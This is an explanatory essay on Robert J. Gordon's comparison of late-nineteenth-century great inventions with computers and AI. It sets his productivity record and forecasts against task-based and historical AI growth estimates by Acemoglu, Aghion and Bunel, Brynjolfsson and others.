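# How Robert J. Gordon's comparison of great inventions shapes debates about AI and economic growth

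## Gordon's great inventions and his productivity record

Robert J. Gordon is an American macroeconomist at Northwestern University who works on productivity, inflation and unemployment. His best-known argument is that a few inventions of the late nineteenth century, among them electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, raised American productivity and living standards in a way that later technology has not matched. He first compared these inventions with computers and the internet, and later with robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth now face the similar question of which earlier technology, if any, AI resembles. Some argue against Gordon directly, and others reach similar conclusions without using his work.

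### Labour productivity, TFP and growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when each worker has more machines or more schooling, so it does not isolate innovation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, and economists usually use its growth to measure innovation's contribution. Gordon calls it multi-factor productivity in his earlier papers.

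Growth accounting is the arithmetic that connects the two. Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, writes it as:

y = m + bh + (1 − b)k

Here y, h and k are the growth rates of output, hours worked and capital, and m is the growth rate of TFP. The weight b is the percentage by which output rises when hours rise by 1%. Subtracting h from both sides gives the growth of labour productivity:

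y − h = m + (1 − b)(k − h)

The last term is "capital deepening", the contribution of a growing stock of capital per hour of work. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and the weight on capital is one-third, the value Gordon treats as typical. Labour productivity then grows by 2% a year. Capital per hour grows by 3%, so capital deepening contributes a third of that, or 1 percentage point. The remaining point is TFP growth. It is calculated as a residual, so it includes whatever the other terms miss, including better management and errors in the price indexes. In his later work, Gordon also subtracts the contribution of rising education before attributing the remainder to innovation.

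### The comparison with computers in 2000

American productivity growth revived after 1995, at the same time as the internet spread and computer prices began to fall by about 31% a year, twice the earlier rate. Many commentators announced a "New Economy" and a new industrial revolution. Gordon tested that description against five clusters of great inventions, each with a main breakthrough between 1860 and 1900:

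- electricity, including electric light, motors and household appliances;
- the internal combustion engine, with cars, lorries and aircraft, and later suburbs and supermarkets;
- petroleum, chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which he groups as ways of rearranging molecules;
- communication and entertainment, from the telephone to radio and film;
- running water, indoor plumbing and urban sanitation.

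Gordon accepted that the revival was real and asked where in the economy it had happened. After he removed a boom's temporary lift to productivity and some small effects of price measurement and workforce quality, an acceleration of 0.62 percentage points a year remained. Investment in computers accounted for 0.33 points of this, and faster TFP growth in the manufacture of computers and the semiconductors in them accounted for the rest. TFP growth had slowed in the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing (the making of long-lived goods such as machinery and cars).

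These numbers covered only four years and could not rule out that computers would eventually raise productivity more widely, so Gordon also argued from the character of the inventions. He reasoned that computing power was growing exponentially while human time stayed fixed, so the most valuable uses came early and later ones added less. His computer was 60 times as fast as the one he bought in 1983, but he could not type or think any faster. He also argued that if the internet had opened up important new uses, purchases of computing power should have become more responsive to falling prices. Instead, for each 1% fall in price, purchases rose by about 1.96% between 1972 and 1987 but by only 1.11% between 1995 and 1999.

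Gordon also considered how new each invention was. Nothing comparable existed before radio and the telephone, whereas the video recorder combined film with television and the mobile phone built on the telephone. Much internet use replaced other forms of entertainment or information, and many company websites duplicated catalogues and shops or were built to defend market share.

Gordon also argued that automation has limits because many jobs need hand-and-eye coordination or personal contact, and he wrote that lorries would always need at least one driver. This is a prediction about engineering, and better machines could disprove it without weakening his account of what electricity did.

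### Gains that could happen only once

Gordon (2012), in *Is US economic growth over?*, places the comparison in a longer history of three industrial revolutions: steam, cotton and early railways between 1750 and 1830, the great inventions between 1870 and 1900, and computers and the internet from about 1960. He argues that many benefits of the great inventions were changes a country can make only once. Travel speeds rose from the horse and the sailing ship to the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners have since flown slightly slower to save fuel. Heating and air conditioning brought indoor temperatures to a steady 72°F (22°C). The American population went from 75% rural to 80% urban.

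Gordon credits the great inventions and their offshoots with 81 years of fast productivity growth, from 1891 to 1972, and the digital revolution with only eight, from 1996 to 2004. By 2012, labour productivity was 9% above where the 1972–96 trend would have put it. It would have been 69% above that level if the faster 1948–72 trend had continued. Gordon concludes that the digital revolution made up for only about 13% of the productivity lost to the slowdown after 1972.

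The argument is strongest for changes with a natural limit, such as the share of people who live in cities. It cannot rule out a kind of improvement that nobody has yet thought to list. Gordon warns against predicting the end of innovation, and recalls the Western Union memo of 1876 that dismissed the telephone.

The same paper contains Gordon's best-known thought experiment. Under option A, a person keeps running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but gives up everything invented since then. Under option B, the person has every later device and service, including Facebook and the iPad, but must carry water in and waste out. Gordon reports that audiences laugh because option A is obviously better. The choice shows how much one old invention is worth, but it is a weaker guide to growth. It compares the entire value of plumbing with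 ten years of additions to digital technology, and the person keeps the earlier benefits of that technology under both options.

Gordon then adds six "headwinds", forces that would hold down the growth of American incomes even if innovation continued at its earlier pace. His "exercise in subtraction" starts from the 1.8% annual growth of output per person between 1987 and 2007:

| Headwind | Deduction (percentage points) | Growth left (% a year) |
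|---|---:|---:|
| Retirement of the baby-boom generation | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Stalled educational attainment | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Globalisation combined with information technology | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Energy and environmental costs | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Household and government debt | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last figure refers to consumption per person among the bottom 99% of earners. Gordon admits that he picked 0.2% for its "shock value", because it matches British growth between 1300 and 1700. Several of the deductions do not concern productivity. Inequality, for example, changes who receives the output of an hour's work but need not change the amount.

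### The special century and the figures by period

Gordon gives the full history in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He calls the years from 1870 to 1970 the "special century", when the great inventions spread through American homes and workplaces and life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 years. He argues that since 1970 digital technology has transformed entertainment, communication and information processing, while progress in food, clothing, housing, transport and health has slowed.

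*Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016) summarises the book's labour productivity figures, and *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (Gordon, 2018) extends the record to 2016. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), an article from *MIT Technology Review*, reports Gordon's TFP figures for two of the periods. The start and end dates of his periods differ by a year or two between works.

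| Period | Measure | Growth (% a year) | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1890–1920 | Labour productivity | 1.50 | Gordon, 2016 |
| 1920–1970 | Labour productivity | 2.82 | Gordon, 2016 |
| 1920–1970 | TFP | 1.89 | *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* |
| 1970–1994 | TFP | 0.57 | *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* |
| 1972–1996 | Labour productivity | 1.38 | Gordon, 2012 |
| 1994–2004 | Labour productivity | 2.26 | Gordon, 2016 |
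| 2004–2012 | Labour productivity | 1.33 | Gordon, 2012 |
| 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, averaged | Labour productivity | 1.38 | Gordon, 2016 |
| 2006–2016 | Labour productivity | 0.97 | Gordon, 2018 |
| 2015–2040 (forecast) | Labour productivity | 1.20 | Gordon, 2016 |

Education and capital deepening contributed about as much to growth in output per hour in 1920–70 as in 1890–1920 and 1970–2014. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two, so it accounts for nearly all of that period's faster growth. Gordon adds that output statistics understate the special century because they omit gains such as the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to below 1% after 1950.

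Other economists have largely accepted the shape of this record. Crafts (2016), in the same symposium on the book, agrees that TFP growth peaked in the middle of the century, and shows that putting a value on lower mortality raises growth further. Gordon credits part of the surge between 1929 and 1950 to New Deal labour policy and wartime production, but Crafts finds the wartime explanation unpersuasive. This disagreement matters for the comparison of inventions because any part of the mid-century peak that policy or war caused cannot be credited to electricity and engines.

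### A ranking and a forecast

Gordon argues that the great inventions did more for productivity and daily life than computers and the internet have done. He also forecasts that slow growth will continue. Later writers often conflate these two separate claims.

In the 2016 summary, Gordon starts his forecast with average labour productivity growth since 1970, leaving out 1994–2004, which he treats as a one-off shift from paper to digital methods. This gives 1.38% a year. He then deducts 0.18 points for slower gains in education, which leaves 1.20% for 2015 to 2040. A fall in hours worked per person lowers growth in output per person to 0.80%. After further deductions for inequality and for the taxes or benefit cuts that public debt will require, the median person's disposable income grows by 0.3% a year.

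Gordon's forecast could be wrong even if his ranking of inventions is right. Between 1994 and 2004, a technology he ranks below the great inventions lifted labour productivity growth to 2.26% a year, the same as the average for 1920 to 2014. Another technology of that rank would be enough to make the forecast wrong for a decade, even if it mattered less than electricity.

Gordon's forecast of slow growth could also be right even if his ranking of inventions is wrong. If computers were as important as the electric motor, growth might still be slow because education has stalled, or because most people work in services that machines barely affect. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose contribution to the symposium Gordon summarises, is pessimistic about growth for the second reason. Clark points out that services make up 80% of the economy's value added, and that many service workers cook,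 clean and serve food much as their predecessors did centuries ago. In VoxEU's *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*, Gordon attributes the coming slowdown to the headwinds alone and assumes that technology will advance at the pace of the previous four decades.

Gordon's decision to leave 1994–2004 out of his starting average links his productivity forecast to his ranking of inventions. Weighting all the years from 1970 to 2015 equally would raise that average from 1.38% to about 1.58%, and the forecast from 1.20% to about 1.40%. Labour productivity in 2040 would then be about 42% above its 2015 level, rather than the 35% Gordon expects. The omission lowers his forecast, but most of the gap between the forecast and growth in the special century would remain without it. Gordon has also revised his forecast without changing his ranking. In *Revisiting U. S. Productivity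 Growth over the Past Century*, he had expected labour productivity to grow by 1.7% a year between 2007 and 2027.

### AI and robots in his work up to 2018

Gordon's forecast already includes some of the benefits of AI. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon, 2016), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he names robotics, AI, 3-D printing and driverless vehicles as the innovations that would deliver the 1.20%. A forecaster who adds the benefits of AI to that figure therefore counts some of them twice.

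Gordon's 2018 paper gives his fullest account of AI before generative models arrived. It starts from the paradox that the number of patents issued in the United States rose by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, while labour productivity grew more slowly than in any previous decade on record. Gordon attributed this partly to useful ideas now taking more effort to find. He cited a calculation by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes 15 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. He also argued that the digital revolution had matured and that the technologies due to follow it would have "evolutionary" effects.

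Gordon observes that companies had already used AI for about two decades in voice recognition, online recommendations and travel booking, and that it had replaced workers gradually. Computers were learning to read medical scans, but mostly alongside radiologists. Business leaders polled by *McKinsey Quarterly* reported that big data and advanced analytics had changed their revenue or costs by less than 1%. He also describes a 2015 competition held by the Pentagon's research agency, in which robots had to climb steps, turn a valve and use a power drill. The winning robot took 45 minutes to do what would take a person ten at most. He adds that a driverless lorry would still need someone to carry the parcel to the door.

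This was a fair description of the technology of the time. It is less secure as a forecast for the next 25 years, because that assumes machines would keep acquiring skills at about the same rate. Gordon also responds to Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs could disappear within 20 years by noting that the economy added 10.1 million jobs in the first four of those years. But net job creation is weak evidence of how many tasks machines have taken over, since displaced workers can find other work.

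### Objections to the book and Gordon's replies

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, reviewed *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* in *Harvard Magazine*. He praises the book's history but rejects its outlook. He argues that the commercial internet changed consumption, leisure and business processes all at once, as Gordon requires of a major invention. He thinks Gordon admires Amazon but does not appreciate how far firms reorganised their work around such services, or how those changes helped world trade to expand. He also doubts that today's headwinds are worse than the bank panics, world wars and Depression that earlier generations overcame.

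Gordon comes closest to answering Greenstein in *Off Its Pinnacle*, though he does not address him directly. He agrees that the web changed business methods in most of the economy, but contends that the change was over by about 2005. Offices had networked computers and flat screens, and shops had barcode scanners and modern supply chains. Online sales were still only about 6% of retail trade. Gordon's position concedes something to Greenstein, because in 2000 he had found no acceleration in TFP outside durable manufacturing, whereas by 2016 he was crediting the internet with a one-time gain in fields as different as farming, finance and health care. Whether that gain has ended remains in dispute.

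Another objection is that the main benefits of recent inventions may still be to come. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that factories took decades to exploit electric motors and that computers would follow the same course. Gordon replied that early electrical equipment was expensive and worked badly, whereas computers were reliable from the start and delivered their largest benefits early. By 2000, businesses had already used them for almost fifty years. The slowdown after 2004 fits his reply better than David's prediction, at least for the computers both men had in mind, but it doesn't show how long firms will need to absorb a later technology.

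The historian Joel Mokyr expects science to change life in the foreseeable future as much as it did in the century and a half after the Civil War. Gordon calculates that fitting 150 years of progress into 50 would require productivity to grow by 6% a year, three times its average since 1865. Mokyr's claim is therefore demanding if progress is measured by productivity. But Gordon also argues in his own book that output statistics miss many of the largest improvements in life, so Mokyr could be right about medicine, for example, even if productivity grew much more slowly than 6%.

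Critics suggest that the productivity statistics overlook free digital services. Gordon answers that measurement would have had to worsen after 1970, improve after 1996 and worsen again after 2006 to produce the pattern in the data. He accepts that one plausible estimate of these uncounted benefits would offset 0.6 points of the slowdown after 2006, but notes that a separate correction for the prices of computing equipment makes the slowdown 0.3 points worse. He adds that the statistics also missed benefits from electric light, washing machines and clean water, and that these were surely larger, though he offers no calculation for this comparison.

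In *Two Books for the Price of One*, Daniel Sichel (2016), an economist who has measured the contribution of computers to growth since the 1990s, calls Gordon's account of the past extraordinary but his account of the future speculative, and sees plenty of room for optimism. The evidence supports a similar distinction. Gordon (2016), in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, answers that his book is mainly about the past, and about why TFP growth since 1970 has averaged only a third of its 1920–70 rate. On that reading, his ranking of the great inventions can stand even if his forecast proves wrong. Gordon later made a public bet on the forecast with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

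## Ten-year forecasts from past inventions and from work tasks

Gordon measures how much faster productivity grew while an invention spread, then asks whether a newer technology belongs in the same class. Some economists forecast AI's effect similarly, choosing an earlier boom and assuming AI will repeat it. Others add up the money AI could save in individual work tasks. The two methods can produce very different ten-year forecasts, and so can two economists who use the same method.

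### Scaling AI to earlier booms

Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France use both methods in *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024). To forecast from past inventions, they compare labour productivity growth before and during two earlier booms. In Europe it rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, as factories adopted electricity. In the United States it rose from 1.4% in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread. Annual growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI matches electricity, or by 0.8 points if it matches computers. Either increase would be large for France, where they estimate underlying productivity growth at 0.5% a year.

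Aghion and Bunel do not list Gordon among their references, but his American figures lead to almost the same estimates. Labour productivity grew 1.32 percentage points a year faster in 1920–70 than in 1890–1920, and 0.88 percentage points faster in 1994–2004 than in 1972–96. The main disagreement is about which boom AI will resemble, and no one can determine that from historical growth rates.

With this subtraction, Aghion and Bunel also attribute the whole acceleration to one technology. Gordon was more careful in 2000, when he removed the temporary effects of a boom before attributing any gains to computers. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914–20 to avoid the effects of the First World War and reconstruction, but Europe was still recovering for part of the 1920s.

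Aghion and Bunel expect AI's productivity gains within the next few years because they date its modern, statistical form to the 1990s and assume a delay of about thirty years between invention and gains. Early electric factories, for example, kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. From the 1910s, small motors let each machine run on its own, so managers could rearrange the factory floor and eventually build assembly lines. Counting the thirty years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would move AI's gains to the 2050s.

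Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost to productivity growth to be temporary. Once AI has spread through the whole economy, they expect productivity to be higher but to grow at its old rate. AI could raise growth permanently if it helps researchers produce new ideas, but they give no figure for this effect.

Comparing AI with past inventions can also lead to a pessimistic forecast. Carl Frey, whose estimate of how many jobs are threatened Gordon disputed, argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) that even the short computer boom will be hard to match. He reasons that AI automates a different kind of work than the personal computer and the internet did, and creates a bottleneck that they largely avoided.

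### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Four economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board use history more cautiously. They ask what type of invention generative AI is, and do not assume a size for its effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe three types, each with an example:

- The light bulb made work safer and easier to see. Productivity grew faster while light bulbs spread, but the direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had them.
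- The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology: it spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions. Each new use brought its own temporary boost, and together the boosts kept growth high for longer.
- The microscope made research itself more productive, so it could raise growth for as long as scientists kept using it to make discoveries.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues updated their evidence in spring 2026 in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. A representative survey by the Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey of mostly large companies put the figure at 88% in November 2025. By the end of 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. The paper cites coding assistants and agents that edit and test software by themselves as further inventions.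 It also calculates that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by 24% a year between 2007 and 2024, which it presents as evidence of continuing improvement.

This is good evidence that generative AI is spreading and improving as the dynamo did. The evidence is weaker on whether firms will reorganise around AI as factories did around the electric motor, and the authors call that question open.

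Their case for the microscope depends on signs that researchers use AI. Scientists send Claude, Anthropic's AI model, far more requests than their share of employment would predict. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI near words such as "research" when speaking to investors. AI-related patents rose by half, but they had reached that level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Patents in the fields closest to generative AI have risen further. None of these indicators measures how much cheaper AI makes a discovery.

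In 2025 the authors cited "substantial evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an aid to invention. In the 2026 abstract they call the evidence "suggestive". They still expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, but they give no number and list several reasons for caution. For example, engineers had solid-state transistors and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. Earlier forms of AI have also contributed to recent growth, so generative AI must match their contribution just to maintain the current growth rate.

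In both versions, the authors thank Gordon and nine other people, including his critic Shane Greenstein, for "helpful conversations." Gordon does not necessarily share their conclusions.

### Adding up savings on tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who won a Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known task-based estimate. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the form Acemoglu uses, Hulten's theorem is:

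TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose a task accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.2%. The approximation works best for small changes, because a large saving would change how much firms spend on the task and therefore its share of GDP.

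Acemoglu takes the first input from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated which tasks language models could speed up. These "exposed" tasks make up about 20% of GDP. He then uses a finding by Maja Svanberg and colleagues that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed tasks that involve computer vision, and applies that percentage to all exposed tasks:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of GDP

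For the saving, he averages two experiments. ChatGPT made professionals about 40% more productive at writing, and an AI assistant made customer-service staff 14% more productive. The average is 27%. These are savings on labour alone, so he multiplies them by labour's share of costs in the exposed tasks:

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4% of total cost

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, a total TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. An April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, which is what the same calculation gives with a labour share of 0.57.

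Acemoglu regards even 0.66% as too high, because the experiments covered work that AI can learn easily. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success, as in keeping maintenance records. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, depend on context and often have no agreed measure of success. He classifies about 73% of the exposed work as easy. For the rest he assumes a labour saving of 7%, half of the customer-service result, which becomes 3.7% of total cost:

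(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also invest in new equipment. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years, depending on how much firms invest.

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. By Gordon's figures, TFP grew by 1.89% a year in 1920–70 (about 21% over a decade) and by 0.57% a year in 1970–94 (about 6% over a decade). The gain Acemoglu estimates would close only about a twentieth of the gap between those two annual rates.

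In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs made a far higher forecast. They predicted that generative AI would add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years after businesses widely adopted it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists their figure alongside later forecasts. They too worked from data on occupational tasks, but they also argued that the predicted gain was roughly the size of the boosts that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. Because their figure is for labour productivity, the closest match in Acemoglu's paper is his GDP gain of between 0.09 and 0.16 points a year. The Goldman Sachs forecast is at least nine times as large.

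### How the same formula gives ten times the gain

Aghion and Bunel's second method uses Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and gives a TFP gain of 0.68 percentage points a year. The inputs below come from a comparison in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, by the MIT Stone Center, a research centre on work and inequality. The last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, from the top down.

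| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs, which determine how much of the economy AI affects, account for most of the difference. Aghion and Bunel's least secure input is the 60%, which they take from a study of the abilities that jobs require, whereas Eloundou and colleagues looked at tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of GDP but assume that the GDP share is similar.

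Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% reflects the cost of computer vision when Svanberg and colleagues did their study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. That rate is close to the 24% fall in chip prices that Baily and colleagues calculate.

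To estimate savings, Aghion and Bunel include a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56% faster. Acemoglu excluded it because the task was too narrow. They also use the customer-service gain after several months, about 25%, instead of Acemoglu's 14%.

Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20% with the other inputs that Aghion and Bunel prefer gives a gain of about 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. This is more than three times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Their range is 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so the formula alone does not rule out either a negligible effect or one as large as electricity's.

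Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, extend the range with three scenarios for the years to 2030. The MIT Stone Center converts them into TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. In the highest scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks, and firms use it in 60% of the cases where it would help. AI's contribution alone would then exceed Gordon's total TFP growth rate for 1920–70, though for six years rather than fifty. Korinek, Jones and colleagues present the scenarios as illustrations of what different assumptions imply, not as forecasts.

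### What Acemoglu's estimate leaves out

Acemoglu does not build on Gordon's work, although his small estimate might seem to confirm Gordon's view that later technology cannot match the great inventions. Neither the May 2024 version of his paper nor the journal text released in October 2024 lists Gordon in its references. The abstract of the final publication, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), keeps the estimates of 0.66% and 0.53%.

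The two economists also measure different things. Acemoglu counts only savings on tasks that people already do. He excludes new tasks and products, though he says these were important for electricity and the internet. Gordon's TFP figures include the effects of new tasks and products, as far as official statistics record them. Comparing 0.07 points with 1.89% therefore sets one part of AI's possible effect against the result of all the innovation of 1920–70.

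A forecaster applying Acemoglu's formula to electricity in 1900 would have counted savings on steam power and gas lighting. The forecaster would have left out radio and washing machines, because nobody yet made them, and probably the assembly line, so the estimate would have been far below electricity's eventual contribution. A low task-based estimate for AI is therefore compatible with AI becoming a great invention, and it cannot show where AI belongs in Gordon's ranking.

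Acemoglu leaves new tasks out of his forecast because they are hard to measure and because he thinks AI companies are more interested in automation and in making money from personal data than in tools that would let workers do new things. Such a tool could, for example, give an electrician reliable, specific advice on an unfamiliar fault. Acemoglu believes much larger gains are possible if the industry changes direction, so his forecast is partly a judgement about what companies will choose to build.

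Acemoglu also warns that some new products may raise GDP while making people worse off. In an experiment with students, TikTok and Instagram users were willing to pay to have everyone in their network, including themselves, leave the platforms. He uses this result in an illustrative calculation in which manipulative uses of AI add 2% to GDP but reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%.

### Acemoglu's inputs in 2026

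Acemoglu's estimates of savings come from experiments with early models, and two studies from 2026 suggest that coding tools now do much more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

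The results differ mainly because they measure different stages of the work. If hours stayed the same, labour per code change fell by 50% when the number of changes doubled, well above Acemoglu's 27%, and labour per release fell by about 23% when releases rose 30%, slightly below his figure. Releases are closer to what GDP measures, since customers do not buy code changes. The first firm had also set an output target, which gives developers a reason to split their work into more changes. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low for writing code but still reasonable for producing software.

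A much higher estimate than his would require AI to take on a wider range of work, because larger savings in the affected tasks would not be enough. A 50% saving in every affected task would raise the ten-year TFP gain to 1.2%. Even if AI did all the labour in those tasks for free, the gain would be only 2.5%, because the tasks make up just 4.6% of GDP.

Evidence on that point is mixed. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. Acemoglu could accept that result, and so could Aghion and Bunel, since firms may still be early in a long adjustment.

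Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter within ten years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

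AI can therefore already contribute to the most difficult mathematical research, which makes this omission harder to defend than it was in 2024. The effect on productivity could still take more than ten years to appear. A theorem raises output only when someone finds a use for it, and many other fields depend on slow physical tests. For example, Aghion and Bunel cite AI systems that propose millions of new materials, which researchers must then test by experiment.

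Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026, he estimated a ten-year TFP gain of about 0.55% and expected that firms would profitably automate about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). In October, in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he agreed that current models have impressive capabilities but suggested that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

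In the June interview, Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and he doubted that it was near. Such a system could work profitably in far more than 5% of tasks, which would make his forecast too low. If it affected half of GDP and saved only as much per task as he already assumes, his formula would give a TFP gain of about 7% over ten years.

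## Productivity statistics and the Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Small productivity gains today could still precede large ones if firms need years to adapt to AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) made that case in reply to Gordon in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, a paper they first circulated in 2017, and Erik Brynjolfsson later bet against Gordon. They accept that American labour productivity growth slowed, from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–16, but reject Gordon's view that this slow growth is normal and likely to continue.

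### Four explanations for slow growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider four reasons why productivity might grow slowly while technology seems to advance quickly:

- False hopes. The technology may achieve less than its promoters expect, as nuclear power did when it failed to become too cheap to meter.
- Mismeasurement. Official statistics may miss the value of free services such as social networks.
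- Concentrated gains. A few firms may capture most of the benefits while others waste resources competing for them. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were online advertising and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss.
- Slow implementation. Firms may need many years to install a technology and reorganise around it.

"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, agrees with Gordon that mismeasurement probably doesn't explain much of the productivity slowdown. The paper finds some evidence that a few firms capture most of the gains from new technology, since the most productive firms have pulled further ahead of average ones. It finds no proof that competition for those gains wastes enough to cancel the benefits. It favours the explanation that new technologies take a long time to put into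 use, because this allows the optimists to be right about the technology and the pessimists to be right about the statistics.

### Past growth as a guide to future growth

To test whether a slow decade predicts another, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared average American growth in each ten-year period since 1948 with growth in the ten years before it. Their equation for labour productivity is:

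next decade's growth = 1.949 + 0.0857 × previous decade's growth

The equation predicts growth of 2.06% a year after a decade at 1.3%, and only slightly more, 2.19%, after a decade at 2.8%. Growth in the previous decade explains less than 1% of the variation in the next. The paper concludes that past stagnation does not justify pessimism about the future.

The test is weaker than it looks because its 50 averages overlap and the data cover fewer than seven separate decades. The paper's adjustment for this overlap extends the margin of error around 0.0857 up to about 0.6. At that value, growth one point below average in one decade would predict growth 0.6 points below average in the next. The result is a good reason not to extend the latest decade's growth rate into the future, but it does not establish that growth will return to 2%. Gordon also starts from a longer average and gives other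 reasons for expecting slow growth, such as stalled progress in education.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer to estimate what particular technologies could do. In 2016, about 3.5 million Americans drove for a living, out of 122 million private workers outside farming. If driverless vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work, the economy could produce its existing output with 120 million workers. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. If AI replaced 60% of the 2.2 million people in call centres, productivity growth would rise by about another 0.1 points a year.

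These calculations show that a few applications could visibly affect national productivity, but the size of the effect depends on how completely machines take over each job. Gordon points out that a driverless lorry still needs someone to carry the parcel to the door, which would reduce the saving. The saving would also be smaller if former drivers moved into less productive work.

### Electricity's two waves

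"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" compares the years since 1970 with 1890–1940, when electric motors and internal combustion engines spread. In both periods, productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, then faster for a decade (1915–24 and 1995–2004), before slowing again. In the earlier period, growth recovered to 2.7% a year in 1933–40, which suggests that a major technology can raise productivity in more than one wave.

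The timing fits less well. In the earlier period, the second wave began 18 years after the first. A second wave 18 years after 1995 would have begun in 2013, but growth stayed slow until the pandemic. The recovery of 1933–40 also followed the Depression, and Gordon credits part of the rise in productivity after 1929 to New Deal labour policy.

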